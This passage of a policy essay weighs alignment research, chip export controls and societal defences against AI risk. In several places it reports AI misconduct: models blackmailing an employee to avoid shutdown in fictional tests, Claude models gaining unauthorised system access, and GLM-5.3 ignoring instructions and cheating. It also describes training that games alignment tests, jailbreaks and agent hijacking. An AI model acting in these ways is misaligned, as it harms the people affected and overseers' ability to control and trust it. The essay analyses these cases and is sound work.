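| 15, alongside 100 who refuse | 64% | 1% |

In this case, safety research is useful even if some developers don't adopt it. If failures are independent, adoption by fifteen of the twenty developers removes about two-thirds of the total risk. If the yearly figures stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 87 per cent with no adopters, 48 per cent with fifteen and 18 per cent with twenty.

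But the five developers who refuse the method together carry a risk of 4.9 per cent a year, so the total could not fall below that even if the method worked perfectly for the other fifteen. Persuading two of the five to adopt the existing method would do more, lowering the total to 4.6 per cent. At some point, then, the best investment in safety is to make the method cheaper or easier to use.

If the number of developers who refuse the method grows from five to a hundred, the total risk rises to about 64 per cent, compared with about 68 per cent if nobody had adopted it. The fifteen careful developers still use the method, but they now reduce the world's risk by less than five percentage points. The sceptic worries about this situation. Whether it arises depends on how cheaply newcomers can build or obtain dangerous AI and how many of them refuse the method.

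The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that developers' systems fail independently. Developers use similar designs, data and training methods, so their systems may fail for similar reasons. The last column of the table shows the extreme case, in which a single cause triggers every failure. The total risk is then no higher than that of the riskiest developer, so it starts at 1 per cent instead of 18.2. But partial adoption no longer helps, because whatever would have made all twenty systems fail will still make the five without the safety method fail. The risk falls only if every developer adopts the method. The truth presumably lies between the two columns, so assuming independence overstates both the starting risk and the value of partial adoption.

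A widely shared method can cause correlated failures. Suppose that all twenty developers adopt it, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it only makes systems look safe and leaves every developer's risk at 1 per cent a year. The total risk would be about 2.8 per cent a year, compared with 2.0 per cent if the method were certain to work. That is still far below the 18.2 per cent risk without the method, so the possibility of a hidden flaw is a poor reason to withhold it, though a good reason to keep testing it and for some developers to use different methods.

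### A method that others could copy

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that models from across the industry, including its own Claude models, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one test, models acting as a company's email assistant learned that an employee who was about to shut them down was having an affair. Some threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced this behaviour, in enough detail for a competitor to try the same method.

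They measured Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three such tests, which gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained copies of it on different sets of examples, whose sizes are given below in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Added training examples | Size | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
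| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| The AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situations helped surprisingly little, but examples that also gave reasons for the behaviour worked much better. In the advice examples, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, yet they worked as well as the best examples with reasons and used about a twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on them also did best on a broader set of tests, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass one test.

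The method needs little training data by the industry's standards. It uses three million tokens, roughly the length of twenty novels, while leading models train on trillions. To make the examples, Claude wrote the dilemmas and the answers, then rewrote each answer to fit a section of its "constitution", Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. The rewriting mattered most, as the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent without it. Kutasov and colleagues hope that other leading developers can apply similar techniques, but warn that other companies' models may respond differently and that details they did not record may matter. They experimented mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

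A competitor in a hurry might copy the wrong method and train its models directly on scenarios like those in alignment tests. When Anthropic did this, its models' scores improved, but their behaviour in broader audits did not. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. A developer that mainly wanted a good score on a public test could still train this way, and would appear to have adopted effective safety methods.

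The technique can also instil values other than Anthropic's. Li and colleagues found that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values if developers first train them on different descriptions of good behaviour. A government that wanted an obedient surveillance tool could copy the method and write its own description.

It is also unclear how far the results extend to situations unlike the tests. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a December statement by the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". The team found that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This suggests that training that carries over well is harder to achieve than it appears from the best rows of the table, though it is consistent with the results from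 May, which already included a kind of training that carried over badly.

Failures at Anthropic in the summer of 2026, three months after it published the method, support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and another that British government testers reported. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. It blamed poor operational security, but also two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

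The weakest assumption in the illustrative example may be that the method cuts each developer's risk to 0.1 per cent a year. If it cut the risk only to 0.5 per cent, the total risk after all twenty developers adopted it would be 9.5 per cent a year instead of 2.0. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, evhub (2025) considers most current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. If that is right, developers can already copy useful methods for current systems, but nobody yet has a method worth copying for the systems that the sceptic fears most.

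### Whether rival developers adopt safety methods

The models of Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI, are a good test of whether developers adopt safety methods, because they are capable, cheap and free to download. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The safety organisation SaferAI then tested the model on offensive hacking and "dual-use" biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications). According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by a few months in ability, and it refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

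The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found more mixed results in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when testers added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, when no malicious purpose was stated. It complied with sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

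CAISI's results help explain why SaferAI found no refusals. Z.ai had evidently trained GLM-5.2 to refuse people who say they are criminals, but the model did not refuse a request for the same technical work when the user left that out. Z.ai had adopted safety methods only in part, and the part it adopted is the easiest to evade.

The comparison with American models is a little unfair to Z.ai. CAISI ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but tested the American models' safeguards with their developers' filters switched on. Some of the gap therefore reflects filters that an open-weight developer cannot attach to a downloaded file, rather than a training method that Z.ai failed to copy, although the reason makes no difference to someone choosing a tool for an attack.

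GLM-5.2 did better at resisting "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, a calendar entry or a document that the model reads while working for a user. None of the 31 published attacks that CAISI tried ever succeeded against it. It also appeared to withstand newly designed attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not for as long as the closed American ones. The commercial argument predicts this, because hijacking hurts Z.ai's own customers, whereas an attack on Chrome hurts other people. Weak safeguards don't seem to have put investors off. CAISI reports that Z.ai's stock-market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July.

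Z.ai was more cautious with its next model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the company delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. KrASIA reported that Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive functions at first to selected partners and verified users, under a "trusted access" programme. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had similarly given a powerful hacking model only to trusted defenders. Z.ai's restrictions were to be temporary, since it intended to publish the weights.

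The extra two weeks don't seem to have achieved much. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the published model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in the comparison, but the result fits what CAISI found for the previous model.

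Companies also differ in what they publish about safety. Anthropic publishes its training methods and accounts of its own models' failures. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, but other Chinese organisations do publish such work. For example, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated a long assessment of the risks of advanced models by the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The knowledge is therefore available in China, but companies vary in whether they act on it. Graham Webster of Stanford University, cited by The Next Web, notes that China's AI rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse of hacking or biology. A Chinese company can therefore face strict rules about its model's political content but little pressure over the tasks that CAISI and SaferAI tested.

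American companies also vary in how well they protect their models, so a developer's nationality is an imperfect guide to its safeguards. The research organisation Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, each of which works on a wide range of forbidden requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These cases are few, and they concern safeguards against misuse more than methods of preventing loss of control. But they show that a capable developer can know about a safety measure and still adopt it late, in part or not at all. The example with fifteen adopters and five refusers is therefore more realistic than the one with twenty adopters.

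### Accidents and deliberate misuse

GLM-5.3 also has faults that its developer, Z.ai, has good reason to fix. The model repeatedly ignored instructions in tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the security company Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 complex simulated cyberattacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) also covers Irregular's findings. A model that ignores instructions and cheats is a nuisance to honest users and criminals alike, and a more capable one could cause a serious accident for either. If someone published an inexpensive remedy, Z.ai would probably use it.

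Even a criminal gang might use a method that keeps its AI agent under control. A gang that wants a ransom gains nothing from an agent that ignores its instructions and attacks the gang's own bank. Methods that prevent loss of control can therefore spread even to people with terrible intentions, although they don't stop those people from using AI to do harm.

Safeguards against misuse spread differently, because the people they are meant to stop will not install them. As long as a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can train it to refuse harmful requests and put a filter in front of it, and these safeguards apply to every user. Better safeguards at a handful of companies can therefore restrain millions of people. This protection fails if a malicious user can get an equally capable model without safeguards, so its value depends on how far the best unprotected model is behind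 the best protected ones.

The two kinds of risk also respond differently to a lower alignment tax. Suppose that, of the five developers among the twenty who refuse the method, four object only to the tax, while the fifth is hostile and would refuse regardless. If researchers nearly eliminate the tax, the four adopt the method. If the hostile developer also has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the total yearly risk falls from 6.3 to 2.9 per cent. But a developer trying to cause a catastrophe may well be more likely to do so than one trying to avoid it. If the hostile developer's chance is 5 per cent, the total is 6.8 per cent even after the other nineteen have adopted the method, and the hostile developer accounts for nearly three-quarters of it.

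## The case for controlling chips, which cannot be copied

A hostile developer can ignore any published safety method, but it still needs many thousands of advanced chips to train a leading model, and it can't download those. The sceptic's premise that no law can keep AI from everyone else is much weaker for chips than for files, because only a few companies make advanced chips, slowly and in few places. Supporters of chip controls mostly accept that nobody can control a model once it is published, but they think governments can still influence who trains the next, stronger one.

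### Why governments can count advanced chips

Very few companies are involved in making an AI chip. A company such as Nvidia designs it, using software that comes mostly from three suppliers, and pays another company, usually TSMC in Taiwan, to make it. TSMC builds up the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon. To print the finest layers, it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which bounce light of a very short wavelength off a patterned mask and onto the disc. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines. Each is about the size of a bus, costs well over $100 million and needs continued servicing by ASML's engineers.

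*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this supply chain with that of nuclear equipment. Each item that the main nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. The companies that are the sole suppliers for a step are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so an agreement among five friendly governments would cover them. China has its own chipmaker, SMIC, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists with TSMC, Intel and Samsung among the few makers of cutting-edge chips. But the Dutch government has never let ASML sell EUV machines to China, so SMIC uses older machines.

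Belfield estimates that the most advanced AI chips are about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a registry could track only those and leave out the chips in phones, cars and laptops. He thinks it could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Buyers also can't rely on a stockpile for long, because each new generation of chips soon makes the last one uncompetitive.

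Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide once they are running. Belfield expects that by 2030 the largest training runs could need a data centre that draws five gigawatts, about as much electricity as a city of a million people. Satellites can photograph such a site while it is being built.

Belfield's case depends on the strongest models continuing to need the most compute. He concedes that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms removed that need, or if developers learned to spread training across many small sites.

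### A plan to keep AI from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Such threats may not deter a terrorist group or a small pariah state, so the paper sets out a three-part plan to deny those groups the means to do harm with AI.

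Compute security means knowing where every high-end chip is. A seller would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned resale. Firms with a good record could skip the application if they reported every chip movement. Officers would visit data centres to compare the racks with the declared list, and tamper-evident cameras would record the racks between visits. Owners would have to prove that they had scrapped an obsolete chip rather than resold it.

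**Information security** means guarding weights and research ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues aim only to protect against well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated employees. They think keeping out a great power's spies would take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies rely on. They also want states to agree that nobody may publish the weights of a model with an expert virologist's skills.

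**AI security** covers safeguards on publicly available models, and is the part of the plan that needs alignment research. Besides the usual refusals and filters, developers would check users' identities, so that a working virologist could do more with a model than an anonymous user could. Governments would test the safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that licensing could keep up with the technology, and would instead presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause a catastrophe.

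Ideally, a group that stole a model would lack the chips to run it at scale, and a group that used the model through an ordinary account would face its safeguards. The plan doesn't require rival powers to trust each other much. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its loose uranium and chemical weapons, because neither country wanted terrorists to have them. Hendrycks and colleagues think China would have the same reason to guard its own AI chips.

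### Checks inside the chip

Smugglers can falsify paperwork, so several proposals would have the chip itself report where it is or what it is doing.

A location check works by timing a chip's reply. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker sealed inside, and sends it back. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive early. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that several servers could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai.

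Manufacturers could also build a chip that stops working unless it regularly receives a new digital permit, much as an owner can remotely disable a stolen iPhone. Another design would connect only to chips on an approved list, so that a smuggler couldn't assemble a large cluster. A third would run finished models but need authorisation to train new ones.

These checks fail if someone extracts the secret key from the chip. A smuggler with the key could leave a small device in Singapore to answer the server while the chip worked in Shanghai. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the checks to reduce the number of working chips in the wrong hands, not to provide perfect security, and they think firmware updates would be enough to begin with. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) is more cautious. It rates hardware-based tracking "low" for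 readiness, the grade for ideas without a working prototype. It gives its top grade to tracking shipments through manufacturers and inspecting data centres, so a government that wanted to act immediately would start with those two methods.

### What an international agreement would have to verify

Rival states would want more than each other's word. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, imagine fitting AI chips with a second processor, inside a tamper-resistant case, that can vouch for what the chip has been doing. They then list what an international body would still have to register and inspect at random:

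| What states would register | What inspectors would look for |
|---|---|
| Chips with the second processor | A missing chip, or signs of tampering |
| Older AI chips without it | Owners gathering them into a powerful unregistered cluster |
| Data centres | Unregistered clusters inside |
| Chip factories | Production lines making unregistered AI chips |
| Chip-making machines | Machines missing from the declared factory or production line |

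Inspectors would need to test only a random sample of chips. If they test one in a thousand and a cheat has tampered with 1,000, the chance of finding at least one tampered chip is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. If the cheat has tampered with 5,000, the chance is over 99 per cent. Belfield similarly argues that training a leading model takes so many chips that random audits would probably find evidence if they were stolen. Audits would often miss a theft of only twenty chips.

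Agreeing on the second processor itself may be harder. China and the United States would each suspect the other's design of hiding a back door. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply its own processor, and that every device would contain both and lock itself if their outputs differed.

Even a good agreement wouldn't cover all computing power. A census of existing chips would miss some, especially those in secret government data centres. Aarne and Petrie would also exempt gaming cards, which would leave a malicious group with enough computing power to run or fine-tune a model. They accept this because they assume the group couldn't get the weights of a powerful model, which is true only of models that stay closed.

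Inspectors would also miss a good deal of research. Scher cites an analysis of the technical innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But researchers need far more computing power to confirm that an idea works at full scale, and that stage is easier to detect.

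None of this would happen quickly. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but Belfield notes that its members did not agree on a model for inspections until the early 1970s.

### American chip controls since October 2022

No such agreement exists. Instead, the United States has its own export controls, which it has expanded since October 2022 to keep advanced chips from China. The first version defined the forbidden chips too narrowly, and Nvidia designed new ones for China that fell just outside the limits. The United States adopted a stricter definition in October 2023. Aarne and Petrie consider it a success, in the sense that people who had been legally avoiding the rules had to turn to smuggling.

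In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and eighteen months later it formally scrapped most of the scheme. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the controls as growing "in fits and starts".

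The smuggling is substantial. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network, broken up by US prosecutors, that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months with falsified shipping papers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is between 750,000 and a million chips if each draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts with its cooling. If the estimate is right, the network was a small part of the trade.

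Part of the evidence comes from public trade statistics. China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are worth 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. The main reason is that Taiwan records where it sends a server, while China records where the server was made, so one shipped through Malaysia appears in China's figures but not in Taiwan's. Many of these are ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the ones that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they were AI servers. The 1.5-gigawatt total also relies on private sources, so outsiders can't fully check it. Still, Belfield's 2024 remark that most assessments found smuggling small and insignificant now looks out of date.

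Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing any. They rented them in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere and sent the work over the internet. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved against this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) gives its purpose as making sure that nobody can use data centres in third countries to get round the existing controls. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule has these main effects:

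- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one.
- Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the user is an American company.
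- Data centres that already provide that much to such customers have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

The market reacted within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that banks put loans on hold for data centres with Chinese tenants. They also point out that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

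Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, reported in July that Moonshot wanted more of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips for a model much larger than Kimi K3. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter who say Moonshot now expects the time between its major releases to double, from six months to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas computing power. One of them said that Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, might slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

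The chip rule is only one cause of these delays. GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* likewise describes pressure from both chip limits and barriers to distillation. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and which the company says performs like models three or four times as large. A company that is short of chips has a strong reason to seek this kind of efficiency.

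Four years of controls have not kept advanced chips out of China, but they have made computing power scarce enough that Chinese companies rent it abroad and plan for losing access to it. Gomes worries about where this activity will go next. If the new rule mostly drives companies from renting to smuggling, governments will know less about who is training what, because an inspector could ask to see the contract and electricity bill for a rented cluster in Malaysia, but not for smuggled chips in an unmarked warehouse.

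### The Cold War precedent

From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan worked through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study in the Texas National Security Review, argues from COCOM's history that the controls on China will weaken with time.

COCOM's export controls did not stop every banned sale. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke the rules by selling the Soviets milling machines used to make submarine propellers. In 1987 American analysts found that the propellers on Soviet submarines had become much quieter, which made the submarines harder to track.

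Its lists also grew. American officials wanted to control only technology of military importance, but almost any advanced technology has some. By the late 1970s they were trying to control know-how as well as products. One official report favoured restricting even commercial computers, arguing that using them would prepare Soviet society for more advanced technology. Longer lists were harder to enforce and gave allies more reasons to cheat. Washington's attempts to punish foreign firms caused crises in its alliances. The chip controls are following the same course. They began with shipments to China and now cover rented computing power anywhere and exports to five more countries.

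In 1978 the official who ran the Pentagon's export controls estimated that the controls under COCOM had helped give the United States a lead of two to five years in electronics. But he was judging his own programme, and the CIA soon reported that the Soviets were catching up faster than expected in military uses of microchips. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes the West's lead mostly to the Soviet economy, which couldn't make good use of the technology it did obtain. Chinese companies can make good use of the technology they obtain.

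The comparison slightly understates the case for chip controls. COCOM tried to restrict everything from software to power-generating equipment, much of which had many suppliers, and it had no monopoly like ASML's to rely on. A lead of two to five years would also matter far more in AI than it did in submarines.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Whether a delay of a year or two is worth having depends on what the controls are for. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes two kinds of target. A frontier target concerns who can build the strongest AI systems at any given time. A fixed-capability target concerns who can reach a particular level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage.

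She illustrates the difference by imagining that engineers kept finding ways to make a small nuclear bomb from smaller amounts of less enriched uranium. At first, governments could cope by monitoring large stocks and advanced enrichment plants. But eventually the traces of uranium in ordinary soil would be enough, and anyone who owned a large enough plot of land would be a suspect. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year. This never happened with nuclear weapons, but the compute needed for a given AI ability does keep falling.

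Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 100,000 H100s today, and that the requirement halves every eight months, as in the estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. In less than five years, the requirement would drop below 760, the threshold in the new American rule. To keep the ability out of reach, the government would have to halve its threshold every eight months too, and would soon be inspecting universities and small businesses. A government that targets only the frontier has an easier job, because the leading developers keep buying more chips, which makes them easier to spot.

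Chip controls are weaker still against people who only want to run a finished model. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fit on eighteen H100s, and the November rule doesn't apply to anything below about forty times that number. Toner considers export controls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many organisations can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

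This is a problem for *Superintelligence Strategy*, which aims its chip controls at terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues support the controls with a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. That is a good reason to expect the developer with the most chips to have the best model, but it doesn't show how many chips a terrorist will need next year. Most of the plan's protection against small groups would have to come from secret weights and from safeguards, and people can copy weights and remove or evade many safeguards. Toner thinks several of the plan's proposals, including the checks inside chips, would do more good in an agreement between the United States and China about the most advanced systems.

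Aarne and Petrie reply that governing frontier AI may be enough, because better algorithms also help the developers with the most chips. Those developers therefore stay ahead and can use their stronger models to build countermeasures before weaker groups catch up. Toner agrees that this could work in some cases, if people use that time, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare.

Her argument is about misuse, and she says it doesn't extend to AI systems that escape human control. Chip controls look more useful against such systems, because the first one capable of escaping will probably belong to one of the few developers with enormous clusters. However, Dynomight's story of the careful builder and the careless acquaintance is about a fixed capability. If the careful builder needs 100,000 chips, controls can hold the acquaintance back for some years, but not "forever", which is how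 long the story requires.

### Fewer developers to persuade

If chip controls work at the frontier, only a few developers need to adopt a safety method for it to cover the most powerful systems. Belfield thinks regulators could focus on five to ten companies. Computing power is also already concentrated by country. Gomes cites figures that put the United States' share of the world's capacity in large AI clusters at about three-quarters and China's at about 15 per cent, although these may omit smuggled chips.

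The earlier example of twenty developers, each with an independent 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, illustrates the possible effect of chip controls. With no controls and no safety method, the total risk was 18.2 per cent a year. If chip controls reduced the number of developers to six, the risk would be 5.9 per cent, close to the 6.3 per cent that results when all twenty continue and fifteen adopt the safety method. If all six remaining developers also adopted the method, the risk would be 0.6 per cent. The figures for six developers hold only if the fourteen excluded developers pose no danger, which is more plausible for loss of control of the most advanced systems than for misuse of weaker ones.

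Chip controls could also help with developers who refuse to adopt safety methods. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which countries could import advanced chips only if they met international safety standards and let inspectors confirm it. A company that ignored a published method because of the alignment tax would have to weigh that tax against losing its supply of chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that their second processor could confirm, without revealing trade secrets, that a developer had followed agreed safety rules during training. Either scheme would need alignment researchers to supply standards that inspectors could test.

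Current American controls do not use this leverage, because they depend mainly on where a company is headquartered. Z.ai could adopt every safety method in the literature and still face the same restrictions, while American companies can buy as many chips as they can afford without adopting any.

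## The case for strengthening defences before capabilities spread

Chip controls can delay the spread of a dangerous AI capability, but they can't prevent it forever, because the computing power it requires keeps falling. Supporters of stronger defences therefore assume that it will spread, and want society to use the delay to make itself harder to harm, for example by repairing the software that hackers would attack and by checking who orders synthetic DNA. If they succeed, fewer people will be able to cause a catastrophe with dangerous AI, even though more people will be able to run it each year.

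### The adaptation buffer

Toner accepts most of the case for non-proliferation. She agrees that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon, that some groups would try, and that a single attack could kill thousands or even millions of people. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must keep such AI out of circulation indefinitely. A dangerous ability usually appears first in a closed model, and some time passes before anyone can download a model that matches it. She calls this period an adaptation buffer, because defenders can use it to prepare for what they know attackers will soon be able to do.

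The useful part of the buffer runs from the first clear warning to the day the ability becomes widely available, so an earlier warning or a later release would lengthen it. Suppose an AI company's tests show in January that its new model can help a novice hack a water company, and an open-weight model can do the same by July. Water companies then have six months to prepare. They would have nine months if the open-weight developer held back the weights until October, or if forecasters saw the ability coming three months before the tests confirmed it.

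Toner supports both. She values the current pattern, in which companies keep their strongest new models private and open-weight equivalents follow later. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that this lag was four to seven months for hacking. For earlier warnings, she points to the uplift studies that AI companies have started to run. In early 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Toner thought this warning was clear enough to start preparing, so by her reckoning the buffer for that ability has been running for nearly two years.

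Many of the preparations she suggests don't involve AI. Governments could help power and water operators rework their security, and plan how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. They could also stockpile protective equipment and pay for treatments that each work against many diseases. She also wants the best models' hacking skills built into ordinary defensive software before attackers have them. She offers these ideas as a sketch and says she is not an expert in either field.

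Toner may disagree with supporters of non-proliferation less than it seems. When she presses them, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her position.

### Why Kapoor and Narayanan think non-proliferation is brittle

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan object that non-proliferation relies on a single bottleneck. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, the controls could fail all at once, and a society that had relied on them would have no other defences. Resilience, by which they mean the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, spreads defences across many organisations, so one discovery is unlikely to defeat them all.

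Kapoor and Narayanan also expect the controls to expand from chips to open weights and paid access, and perhaps even to where researchers may travel. They ask supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop. They expect other powerful digital technologies to follow AI and lead to the same demands for control, whereas the nuclear regime, once built, did not need rebuilding every few years.

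One precedent for resilience is software that finds security flaws automatically. A "fuzzer" feeds a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs until it fails. A "symbolic execution engine" works out mathematically which inputs would lead a program into each part of its code. These tools have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them, including criminals. Yet they became mainly defensive, because a program's owners can see its source code and fix flaws before release.

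Fuzzing is an encouraging but incomplete precedent. It dates from the late 1980s, so defenders had decades to get used to it, and a fuzzer usually just reports that a program crashed. A skilled person still had to turn the crash into an attack, break into a network with it and move around inside. AI agents can now do some of that work too. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that earlier transitions were painful, when 15-year-olds could take down leading websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids face real risks this time.

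### Three places to stop an attack

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a more systematic way to look for defences. It divides the path from a new AI ability to its consequences into five steps: someone develops the ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes some initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Alignment research, licensing and chip controls mostly act on the first two steps. The paper uses "adaptation" to mean acting on the last three, taking development and spread as given.

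| Kind of adaptation | What it reduces | Cyberattack on a power grid | Release of an engineered germ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Attempts | International agreements to prosecute attackers | Screening of DNA orders |
| Defence | Attempts that succeed | AI that finds and repairs flaws | Masks and early detection |
| Remedy | Damage from a success | Backup power for hospitals | Vaccines and treatments |

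To adapt, a society has to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked, then start again. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the ability to keep doing this. They note that society took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood. AI leaves less time to respond. They cite estimates that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later a company was offering the same performance for a tenth of that.

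### Project Glasswing

Cybersecurity is the best test so far of whether defenders can use the time before capabilities spread. In April 2026 Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking to release. Instead it gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws in that software before similar models became common.

Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that partners using the model found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

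Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, the freely available code that underlies much of the internet and that volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and, by the model's estimate, found 6,202 serious flaws. People then had to check each one, write a report and design a repair. By late May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

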